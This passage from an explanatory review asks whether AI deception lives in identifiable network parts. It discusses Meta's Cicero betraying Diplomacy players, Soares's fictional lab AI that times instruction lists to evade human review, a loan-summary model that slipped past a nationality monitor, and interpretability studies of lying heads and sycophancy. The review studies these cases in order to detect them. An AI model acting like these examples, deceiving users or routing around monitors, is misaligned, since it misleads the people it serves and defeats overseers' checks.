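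The essay *we need to talk about cicero* explains how the developers' account could hold even in this example. Cicero recalculates its intents after every message it sends or receives, so it may have planned to attack when it wrote to Germany, to defend when it wrote to England, and to attack again when it returned to Germany. Every message would then have been honest when Cicero sent it. The essay rejects this reading as absurd, partly because a plan that changes every few seconds is hardly an intention. But it also quotes Meta's statement that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game. If so, it is hard to see which part of the system could have planned to win England's trust.

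Participants in the forum discussion of Cicero suggested another explanation, that the system sincerely mispredicts its own behavior. One argued that it overestimates how cooperative it will be, and that training favors this error because sincere promises persuade people. Another replied that nobody had shown that Cicero models its future behavior in this way. He thought the language model was more like a press secretary who is told the current plan but not the alternatives.

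Counting broken promises does not settle whether a model intends to deceive. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and human players. By their measure, Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans, while humans did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. The players still suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. The measure is rough, since only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. It also compares what players promised with their final orders, so it can't distinguish a lie from a later change of plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change as deception anyway, because it leaves the listener with a false belief.

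Cicero's intents are much easier to read than anything in an ordinary language model. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged them directly, but had to ask the human players to type in their plans. A similar log of Cicero's intents at each message in the North Sea game would show what it planned when it wrote to England. If it planned to attack, it was lying in the ordinary sense, and a monitor comparing its messages with its intents could have caught the lie.

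If Cicero planned to defend England when it made the promise, the same monitor would have found nothing wrong, and England would still have been betrayed. This would not contradict the claim that a model can't conceal an intention without showing it, because Cicero would have had no intention to conceal, but it would make the claim much less useful as protection. A betrayal can depend on messages that arrive after the promise, and the activations at the time of the promise can't contain information about messages that the system couldn't predict.

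### Deception out of ordinary problem-solving

Cicero's planner and language model are separate by design. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares imagines a more general system in which useful habits of thought combine into deception. The system is an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab run by humans. Its developers trained it against deception, and it learned an internal check that stops any thought about getting around human review. It notices that long lists of instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because humans review the lists, but the check stops the AI from thinking about that, so its attempts to understand the delays keep stalling.

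The AI then uses a method that has worked on other problems and translates the situation into an abstract graph. Some nodes represent the human operators, and the connection weights represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. The AI searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long list after a dozen or so much shorter ones. The check isn't triggered, because it has never been needed for graphs. Extending it to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

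Soares calls the story implausible in its details, and it is not evidence about how any existing network works. Its more general point is easier to accept. If deceiving the operators would help an AI reach its goal, an AI that is good at finding and using facts about the world may discover and use this one in a way its developers did not foresee. This is a problem for the region reading, which requires people to identify the relevant part in advance. It is much less of a problem for the trace reading, because the graph explicitly represents the operators and how careful they are, and someone who could interpret it would see what the AI was doing.

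*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* itself contains a reply to both Soares and the chess program. Strategic deception seems to need several simpler capabilities. The deceiver must model the world, itself and the listener, pursue a goal over time, and hide part of its reasoning if someone is monitoring what it writes down. Some of these capabilities might correspond to an internal part even if deception as a whole does not. Models already infer a user's age, gender, education and social status from conversation, so researchers could study such abilities in everyday use without waiting for a model to scheme.

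Honest models need most of these capabilities too. A tutor who corrects a student's misunderstanding has to represent the student's false belief, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a model represented someone's false belief would go off constantly. Finding such a capability missing would be more informative, since a model that represents nothing about its listener can't be deceiving that listener strategically. But this conclusion is justified only if the observer has checked every place where the model could represent the listener. In Soares's story, one of those places is a graph that the AI built only when it got stuck.

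### Why trained reflexes may have nothing in common

The argument from simpler capabilities doesn't apply to conditioned deception, which needs no model of the listener. Smith and colleagues expect by default that each case of conditioned deception has its own mechanism, and the way training works gives some reason to agree. To produce a reflex, training only has to connect a cue to a response. A model that gives wrong answers to users named Alice has to recognize a name and alter its answer, while a model trained always to call the sky green doesn't have to do either. We might call both models deceptive because of their effect on listeners, but their training doesn't require them to share a mechanism.

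Smith and colleagues discuss a less artificial example, a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the final decisions. The researchers who built it set up the rewards to favor applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically, which got past the monitor and still earned the reward. It might have been planning to hide the information or just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say someone would have to investigate.

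If it was a habit, there would be no particular reason to expect a detector fitted to the Alice model to react to the loan summaries. Smith and colleagues add that a detector that caught every case of strategic deception might miss reflexes like these. They could be wrong to expect separate mechanisms, because fine-tuning starts with a network that can already write a liar's lines in a story, and changing when the network does so may be easier than building a new mechanism. They themselves mention *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in other ways.

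## How far large networks divide their functions among separate parts

Whether fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms or builds new ones depends partly on how the network already divides its work. The human brain has a marked division of labor. For example, damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere can severely impair language while leaving formal reasoning intact. If language models divided their work in this way, it would be more plausible that a separate part handles deception.

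A network can be modular in its structure or in its function. It is structurally modular if its weights form clusters, with strong connections inside each cluster and weak ones between clusters. It is functionally modular if different tasks depend on different parts, wherever those parts are. The claim about deception requires only functional modularity. A thousand neurons scattered over forty layers could count as a region if someone could list them in advance.

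Ordinary transformers are not designed to be modular, but training sometimes makes a network modular. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence of this from Csordás and colleagues (2020) and Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021). It also describes a 2022 experiment in which an image network trained on both faces and objects split into two subnetworks, one for each. Large language models have to do far more than recognize two kinds of picture, and the paper's own study gives the best evidence so far that they also divide their work among separate parts.

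### Forty-six tasks in six models

The study covers 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the brain. Every task consists of pairs of prompts that are almost identical but have different right answers. In one social task, the model has to identify how Ali feels after winning a competition in the first prompt and losing it in the second.

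To find the neurons a task depends on, the researchers could have patched each neuron separately, but the six models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each. They used *attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects at once. The score of a neuron is

(*z* − *z*′) × *g*,

where *z* is its activation on the original prompt, *z*′ is its activation on the alternative prompt, and *g* is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer grows as the activation rises. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and also influences the answer. The researchers added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

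They then compared these sets for every pair of tasks. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. These figures are Jaccard indices, meaning that they divide the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them. For two sets of equal size that share a fraction *s* of their members, the Jaccard index is *J* = *s*/(2 − *s*), so

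*s* = 2*J*/(1 + *J*) = 0.258/1.129 ≈ 23%.

Two tasks from the same domain share a little under a quarter of their most important neurons, while tasks from different domains share about 6%. Different domains therefore rely on clearly different sets of neurons, but these sets still overlap about sixty times more than the 0.1% expected by chance for random sets of this size.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's accuracy. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced their activations with the values they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results varied a good deal between domains.

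| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain (Jaccard) | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

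Social reasoning is the domain most relevant to deception, because a strategic liar has to judge what the listener believes. It also has the weakest result, since the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). With only nine tasks, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The intervention was also harsher than removing the neurons. In the competition example, it gives them the activations they would have if Ali had lost, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the activations to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, performance fell by 6.2 points instead of 32.9 within formal reasoning, and by 1.5 points instead of 5.6 within social reasoning. The model therefore still performs quite well without the neurons. This counts against the region reading, which predicts that a model can't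 do the task once the region is gone.

The division also weakens as the sets grow. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of this, but the division also weakened in the ablations. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. A small core of neurons seems to be specialized, while many others contribute a little to every domain.

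The pattern might come from the prompts rather than the models, because social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. Han and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, an early model that could do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a weak version of the pattern, nearly all of it from the language tasks. Without those tasks, the overlap within domains was only 1.57 times the overlap between domains (*p* = 0.05). They reasonably conclude that the division depends on being able to solve the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

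A more direct check compared clustering the tasks by their shared neurons with clustering them by the meaning of their prompts, as measured by a separate sentence model. Clustering by neurons recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while clustering by meaning scored 0.39. After the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks from different domains. The difference was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations with three cruder measures of similarity, but only 0.14 with the sentence model. So part of what looks like a division by kind of reasoning may be a division by topic.

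### Mixed results for reasoning

Other researchers have had more trouble separating one kind of reasoning from another. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, borrowed a method from brain imaging. They gave models ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about a photograph that no longer matched the scene. Both kinds of story involve an outdated representation, but only the first involves a mind. They also contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, then switched off the 1% of units that each contrast picked out.

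Jamaa and colleagues switched off the false-belief units in 11 language models. This did not hurt performance on tests of reasoning about other minds significantly more than switching off random units did, and the arithmetic units mattered more for those tests than the false-belief units. The result doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Jamaa and colleagues chose units by how active they were, and a unit can be active during a task without contributing to it. A search for a lying region that compares activity during lies and honest answers could therefore pick out units that don't contribute to lying.

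The small number of stories may also have been a problem. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, generated 100 new stories for each condition and did find units that mattered causally for reasoning about other minds. Their main question was whether models use the same machinery to interpret indirect remarks, and the evidence was suggestive. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68, and accuracy on tests of other minds predicted the understanding of indirect remarks better than general language ability did. A correlation between scores is weak evidence of shared parts, since better models tend to score higher on everything, but the comparison with language ability strengthens the case. If models do share this machinery, even social reasoning and language use are not clearly separate.

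The size of the parts also matters. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied whole architectural modules of Llama-type models instead of single neurons. They linked the modules to skills by measuring which modules mattered for which datasets, then grouped them with an algorithm that favors dense connections within groups and sparse ones between them. The groups of skills did not match the standard categories of cognitive science. Fine-tuning only the modules associated with a skill gave no clear advantage over fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen modules.

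Consistent with this, Han and colleagues found that the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. A method that treats large blocks as units would therefore mix them together. If deception has a region, it may likewise be a set of neurons that shares its layers with neurons for other functions.

A study's method can also produce a neat division between parts. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into modules without specifying the functions in advance. The modules had recognizable topics, but the algorithm had to put every neuron into exactly one module, so their lack of overlap is an assumption of the study rather than a finding.

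### Why one neuron can serve many features

Neurons that take part in several tasks are what we should expect if networks use superposition. The argument depends on a fact about spaces with many dimensions. Take two random vectors of length one in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is then just the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of its 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/4,096 on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

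√(1/4,096) = 1/64 ≈ 0.016,

which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but a huge number of nearly perpendicular ones. Among 100,000 random directions, we expect fewer than one pair to have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value.

Suppose a layer represents each active feature by adding a vector along that feature's direction, and 20 other features are active at the same strength as the one we want to read. Measuring along our feature's direction gives 1 from that feature and about 1/64, positive or negative, from each of the others. These errors partly cancel and typically total √20/64 ≈ 0.07, so the feature is easy to read. With 4,096 other features active, the error would typically be as large as the signal, so superposition works only while most features are inactive.

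Now suppose that each of the 4,096 coordinates is the activation of one neuron. A neuron's axis is one more direction, so every active feature changes the neuron's activation by about 1/64. When the neuron is more active than usual, any of 100,000 features might be responsible. Ablating the neuron removes only about 1/4,096 of each feature, and ablating 41 random neurons, or 1% of the layer, would still leave about 99% of every feature. But erasing the direction of a single feature removes that feature completely and weakens a typical other feature by only 1/4,096.

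Superposition is a serious problem for identifying functions from individual neurons, but much less of one for identifying them from directions in activation space. The architecture specifies the neurons but not the directions, so people have to find these, usually from examples they have already labeled. This makes it hard to identify in advance the direction for a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

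Features seem to line up with neurons to some degree, and the degree may vary from one feature to another. If features were spread across neurons as evenly as random directions are, zeroing 0.1% of a model's neurons would do almost nothing, and the losses of 6 to 8 points in language and formal reasoning would be hard to explain.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) summarizes a prediction from Elhage and colleagues, who set out the theory of superposition in 2022. Features that rarely occur together can share neurons because they seldom interfere with each other, while features that often occur together tend to get perpendicular directions. A feature for the model's own lies would presumably be active only rarely, so it is a good candidate for sharing neurons with something unrelated rather than having its own.

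### Experts that serve several subjects

Some models have separate parts by design. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer replaces the usual block of neurons with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Lasy and colleagues report that such models can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters on a given input. If one expert handled deception, as others might handle medicine or mathematics, a monitor would only have to watch the router.

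Lasy and colleagues tested two models, including gpt-oss-20b, to see whether each expert handles a single subject. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, then sorted all these features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled a single subject, its features should all fall into one cluster, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, which is closer to random than to a single subject.

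One suggestion is that each expert in a mixture-of-experts model handles several unrelated narrow topics, in a kind of superposition at the level of experts. Unrelated topics rarely come up together, so they don't interfere with each other. Training also penalizes the router for using some experts more than others, so when a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread them over all the experts.

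Specialization is clearer among the neurons inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron in six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains.

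These percentages are shares of a set, so we should compare them with the 23% and 6% we calculated earlier, not with the Jaccard indices. The comparison is still not fair, because Zhou and colleagues compared two samples of the same mix of texts, while the earlier figures come from different tasks. Sets of this size would also share 6.25% by chance, far more than the 0.1% in the earlier study.

Between 13% and 23% of experts, depending on the model, held most of the neurons specific to a single domain, and the router tended to send text from that domain to those experts. But the same experts were also used for other domains. An expert can therefore be chosen more often for medical text without being specialized in medicine, which makes the router's choices a poor guide to what a model is doing.

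The format of the task mattered as well as the subject. Within a subject, the neurons for multiple-choice questions and the neurons for free-form answers overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. This suggests another reason for caution about the 46 tasks, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples. In research on lying, if the lies are role-played conversations and the honest answers are replies to quiz questions, the neurons that distinguish them may reflect the difference in format.

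### Training a network to keep functions apart

Researchers can also force a network to be more modular. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI, keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily contribute to many features at once.

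Researchers tested the models on 20 simple Python coding tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar quality.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head then carries the second neuron's information to the end of the string. In general, each task's circuit could perform the task by itself, and ablating it severely damaged performance even though the rest of the model was intact. To show that a deceptive model has to reason through an identifiable region, researchers would need a similar result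 for deception.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, which was not the case in ordinary models.

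Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They could not yet keep the circuits interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the smallest model in the study of 46 tasks has 24 billion parameters. They have preliminary results with "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. This might eventually allow people to study a deceptive model through a sparse copy, but completing Python code is a very different task from lying to a user.

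*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the changes by a mask that depends on the example, so that chosen data can update only a chosen region. In principle, developers could make all examples of deception update a single region, then delete or monitor that region.

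To do that, someone would have to recognize and label the deceptive examples in the training data. The mask places no special limit on what the rest of the network learns from unlabeled data. The AI in Soares's story deceived its operators using general problem-solving skills, and no one would have thought to label the training data for those skills as deceptive. The method looks more promising for known kinds of lies than for a strategy the model develops on its own.

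A third approach arranges a model's units on a simulated sheet of brain tissue and trains them with an objective that favors orderly maps. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) obtained separate networks for language, demanding mathematics and reasoning about other minds. They measured selectivity with *d*′, the gap between a network's responses to two kinds of input, relative to their spread. Although the training encouraged separate regions, the network for reasoning about other minds was the least selective, with a *d*′ of 0.15, compared with 0.54 for mathematics and 1.39 for language.

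### From subjects to honesty

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, so an honest model warns the user, while a model trying to harm the user says the mixture is safe. Both models use chemistry to recognize the danger, social reasoning to work out what the user needs to know or will believe, and language to write the answer. If a network kept these three functions perfectly separate, an observer could tell from the active parts that the conversation was about chemicals, but not whether the answer was honest.

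None of the 46 tasks requires the model to lie, and Han and colleagues kept only the pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly. In the question closest to dishonesty, the model judges whether it was moral of Ali, a character in a story, to refuse to lie for a friend. The results therefore make it more believable that large networks have functional parts, but they are not evidence that honesty and deception use different parts.

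Researchers could use the same method to look for such a difference by collecting lies and honest answers about chemistry, history and medicine, then finding the most important neurons for each of the six combinations. If models divide their work only by subject, a lie about chemistry should share most of its important neurons with an honest answer about chemistry. If deception has its own part, some neurons should be important for lies about all three subjects but not for honest answers. Models could also divide their work by subject and still have a small set of neurons that is important for lies about every subject. *Localizing Lying in Llama* did find some attention heads that matter when a prompt tells the model to lie.

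Attribution patching finds only what differs within a pair of prompts, so much would depend on how the researchers paired them. If both prompts ask for a lie but involve different facts, the method will mostly find neurons for the subject matter, such as chemistry. If the facts are the same but only one prompt asks for a lie, it may find neurons that respond to the instruction. A model that lies without being instructed to might not use those neurons.

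The best reason to expect a separate part is Han and colleagues' explanation of their results. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to work out the logic of the alibis, the motives of the suspects and the path of a bullet, all at once. Separate neurons keep these computations from interfering with one another, both during learning and in use. A liar also has to keep what is true apart from what it is claiming, and the same pressure could lead a network to represent the two separately.

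But a model can separate truth from claim without having a part for deception. The model in the square of beliefs and assertions separates them perfectly and has no deception variable.

Even an ablation that stopped a model from lying would need a control. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that were highly active on prompts from four very different kinds of task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90, or 0.0072% of the total, counting channels in the attention layers as neurons too. When they switched these off, the model's accuracy on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual problems fell to zero. Switching off 90 random neurons had little effect.

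Attribution patching could easily miss neurons that the model needs for every answer, because their activations vary little from one prompt to another. Ablating these neurons would also stop the model from lying, but only because it could no longer give a sensible answer to anything. To show that a set of neurons is a region for deception, researchers would have to ablate it and find that the model can no longer lie about chemistry but that its honest answers about chemistry are as good as before.

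## Which components matter when a model lies, and whether it could do without them

Several groups have run experiments close to this one, though mostly on attention heads rather than neurons, and mostly on lies that the prompt asked for. The usual tool is activation patching. The true-or-false questions in *Localizing Lying in Llama* make a good example because every answer was a single word. The model, Llama-2-70b-chat, has 5,120 attention heads. The procedure was roughly this:

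1. Run the model on a question under an honest system prompt, and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the same question under a system prompt that tells it to lie.
3. Repeat the lying run, but replace the output of one head, or of a chosen set of heads, with the stored output from the honest run. The later layers compute the rest as usual.
4. Check how far the answer has moved toward the honest one.

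Let *d* be the score the model gives the right answer minus the score it gives the wrong one, so that *d* is positive when the model favors the truth. The normalized effect of a patch is

*E* = (*d*(patched) − *d*(lying)) / (*d*(honest) − *d*(lying)).

A patch's effect is 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it makes the lying run as truthful as the honest one.

Suppose that in a tiny model, three things add up to *d*: head A, head B, and everything else.

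| Run | Head A | Head B | Everything else | *d* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +3 | +3 | +2 | +8 | truth |
| Lying | −3 | −3 | +2 | −4 | lie |
| Lying, with A's honest output patched in | +3 | −3 | +2 | +2 | truth |
| Lying, with A ablated | 0 | −3 | +2 | −1 | lie |
| Lying, with A and B ablated | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 | truth |

Patching A moves *d* from −4 to +2, so *E* = 6/12 = 0.5, which is enough to change the answer. But when we ablate A, the model still lies, because B also pushes toward the lie. The two results differ because patching removes A's push toward the lie and adds a push toward the truth, while ablation only removes the first push. So A isn't necessary for the lie, even though patching it is sufficient to change the answer. The same is true of B. The model needs at least one of the two heads to lie, which ablating them one at a time would never show.

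Patching A alone can stop the lie but can't produce one. When we copy A's lying output into the honest run, *d* falls from +8 to +2 and the model still tells the truth.

### Forty-six heads in Llama

The same formula works with accuracy in place of *d*. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, the model got 96.2% of questions about scientific facts right under the honest prompt and 4.4% under the lying prompt. With honest outputs patched into 46 heads, the lying model got 83.0% right, so

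*E* = (83.0 − 4.4)/(96.2 − 4.4) ≈ 0.86.

To find these heads, the researchers first patched whole blocks of five layers. Layers 19 to 23 stood out, and patching all 320 heads there brought accuracy to about 64%. Using 50 questions, they then left one head at a time out of the patch and kept the 46 heads whose omission lowered accuracy. Patching these 46 worked better than patching all 320, perhaps because some of the other heads make the honest answer less likely. The heads had to be patched at many token positions, since patching only the last position raised accuracy to just 8.8%.

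How well the set carried over to other topics depended on the topic and on how the prompt asked for the lie. With the same prompts, *E* was about 0.81 for statements about cities but only 0.33 for statements about inventions. When the prompt just asked for inaccurate answers, the patched model reached 44.0% on scientific facts.

For a prompt that asked for answers "in a deceptive manner", replacing the 46 heads' outputs in the lying model with honest ones raised its accuracy from 8.2% to 88.7%. Replacing the honest model's with lying ones lowered its accuracy only from 96.2% to 71.1%. Much like head A, the 46 heads were enough to stop most of these lies but not to produce most of them, so other components must contribute.

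The researchers call their setting a toy scenario. They also say the signal they found could represent the truth, the intention to lie, or just the word the model is about to output.

### Later searches for the heads behind a lie

*Interpretability of LLM Deception*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, extended the search to 20 models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It describes a protocol for inducing the models to lie knowingly, and reports that a "surprisingly sparse" set of layers and heads was causally responsible for the lying in all of them. The result for Llama-2 is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to that model. The paper divides the formation of a lie into three stages. The responsible layers belonged to the last stage, and steering effectively reduced lying only when it was applied to those layers.

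*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) and *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also examine instructed lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) examines the hardest case, deception that no prompt requested.

| Study | Model | Lies | Heads | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Localizing Lying in Llama* | Llama-2-70b-chat | Instructed, true-or-false | 46 (0.9%) | Patch honest outputs into lying runs | Accuracy moves 86% of the way to honest |
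| Huan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instructed, one-word answers | 12 (1.2%) | Set outputs to zero | Lying falls to the honest error rate |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instructed, true-or-false | A handful | Patch average lying outputs into honest runs | Most of the shift toward lying |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Four reasoning models, 7B–20B | Unprompted, five scenarios | 8–128 (0.8–8.3%) | Patch honest outputs into a deceptive sentence | Probability per token falls by 31–77% in new scenarios |

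Huan and colleagues come closest to testing whether a lie needs particular heads, because they set a head's output to zero without putting honest information in its place. They used questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when honest and incorrectly when told to lie. They zeroed each head in turn, found the one whose loss reduced lying the most, and left it zeroed while they searched for the next. The effect extended to longer answers. When told to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads zeroed it described the founder of Amazon.

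They also traced how the model produces a lie. Chat models insert a few fixed markers between the user's question and the assistant's answer. At these positions, attention brings in information about the subject of the question around layer 10 and about the words that ask for a lie around layers 11 and 12. The last position picks up the result around layer 13. Blocking any of these steps interfered with lying. Zeroing the neuron blocks at the markers in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth, and it affected honest answers much less.

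The 12 heads might matter because they carry instructions of many kinds, including the instruction to lie. One of the steps picks up the word "lie", and a model that misses the instruction will answer honestly by default. Removing the heads would then stop the model from obeying this instruction without making it any less able to deceive. We could test this by zeroing the same heads and giving the model another instruction that goes against its default, such as naming a country's second-largest city instead of its capital. If the model obeyed that instruction but still couldn't lie, the heads would look much more specific to lying.

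There is some reason to take the deflating explanation seriously. Yang and colleagues found the same reversal between earlier and later layers that probes had shown in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. When the model is prompted to lie, the direction that separates true statements from false ones gradually rotates until it points almost opposite to the direction under honest prompts. The patches that changed the model's answers also produced this rotation, while patching the same number of random heads barely affected the answers or the rotation.

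But a similar rotation occurs when the model has to say whether an object is to the left or right from another person's point of view, which involves no dishonesty. It doesn't occur when the model gets a fact wrong out of ignorance. So the rotation may occur whenever a model works out one answer and has to convert it into another. The patching experiments covered only lying, so it is still unclear whether the same heads do the conversion in both tasks. If they do, a developer who removed them to prevent lies would also damage the model's ability to answer from another person's point of view.

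### When no prompt asks for the lie

Merrill and Srivastava avoid the problem of instructions by giving models a reason to deceive without telling them to. In one scenario, the model plays a card game in which it places cards face down and announces their rank, and bluffing can help it win. In others, it sells a used car with hidden defects, or negotiates a salary and can invent a better offer from another company. The rules of each scenario determine whether the model deceived, without anyone having to judge.

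The models reason in writing before they act. To find out when a model settles on deceiving, the researchers cut its reasoning off after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations from that point, and counted how many ended in deception. Sometimes a single sentence raised this share by more than 30 percentage points, and the researchers treated that sentence as the point where the model committed to deceiving. They then patched in head outputs from an honest continuation of the same reasoning and measured how much this lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence.

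The heads were chosen using only the card game, but patching them in the other four scenarios also reduced the probability much more than patching random heads did. This is the best evidence so far that such heads can be identified in advance, because selling cars and bluffing at cards have little vocabulary in common. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, the model with the largest effect. There, patching random heads reduced the probability by about 27%, and a control that added an unrelated deceptive direction at the chosen heads reduced it by 50.6%. Much of the 77.3% reduction from honest patching may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to interference.

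The measure is an average probability per token, so a fall of 50% halves the probability of a typical token. For a sentence of 15 tokens, the probability of the whole sentence falls by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. The model becomes extremely unlikely to write that exact sentence, but it could still announce its bluff in other words, or two sentences later.

A test of the model's behavior gave a more modest result. For one model, the researchers steered the heads toward honesty during the first 50 tokens after the cut, and the share of deceptive continuations fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They describe this drop as a lower bound on the effect, since the model could commit to deception again once the steering stopped. Steering with an average direction is also cruder than patching.

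Depending on the model, only 16.0% to 58.2% of deceptive traces contained a jump large enough to count as a moment of commitment, so the patch had nothing to target in the rest. These experiments don't show whether the heads matter as much when a model becomes deceptive gradually. Some of the behavior may also not be deception. In a scenario where the model guides someone through a maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it's an honest mistake.

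### Heads that suffice but may not be needed

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ran both kinds of test on the same heads. The study looked mainly at sycophancy, where a user states a wrong answer and the model agrees. In twelve models, the heads whose outputs changed most between right and wrong user opinions were largely the same ones whose outputs changed most between true and false statements. In the seven models that Pandey also told to lie, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also among the top heads for instructed lying. By chance, the two lists would share about one head.

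Pandey tested sufficiency by patching outputs from runs with correct answers into the shared heads, and necessity by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. In Mistral-7B, the heads passed both tests, with effects of 19.4% and 12.9%, compared with 1.0% and 0.5% for random heads. In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, patching had an effect of about 13%, but the heads failed the necessity test, with effects in the wrong direction (−5.2% and −20.1%).

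Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy, which he expects in large models. That plausibly explains the result for the first Llama, but it may not fully explain the second, because redundancy alone should produce an effect near zero. Both models come from one family, so it would be premature to conclude that lies in large models generally have no necessary heads. But *Localizing Lying in Llama* also studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and its main evidence comes from patching, the kind of test these two models passed.

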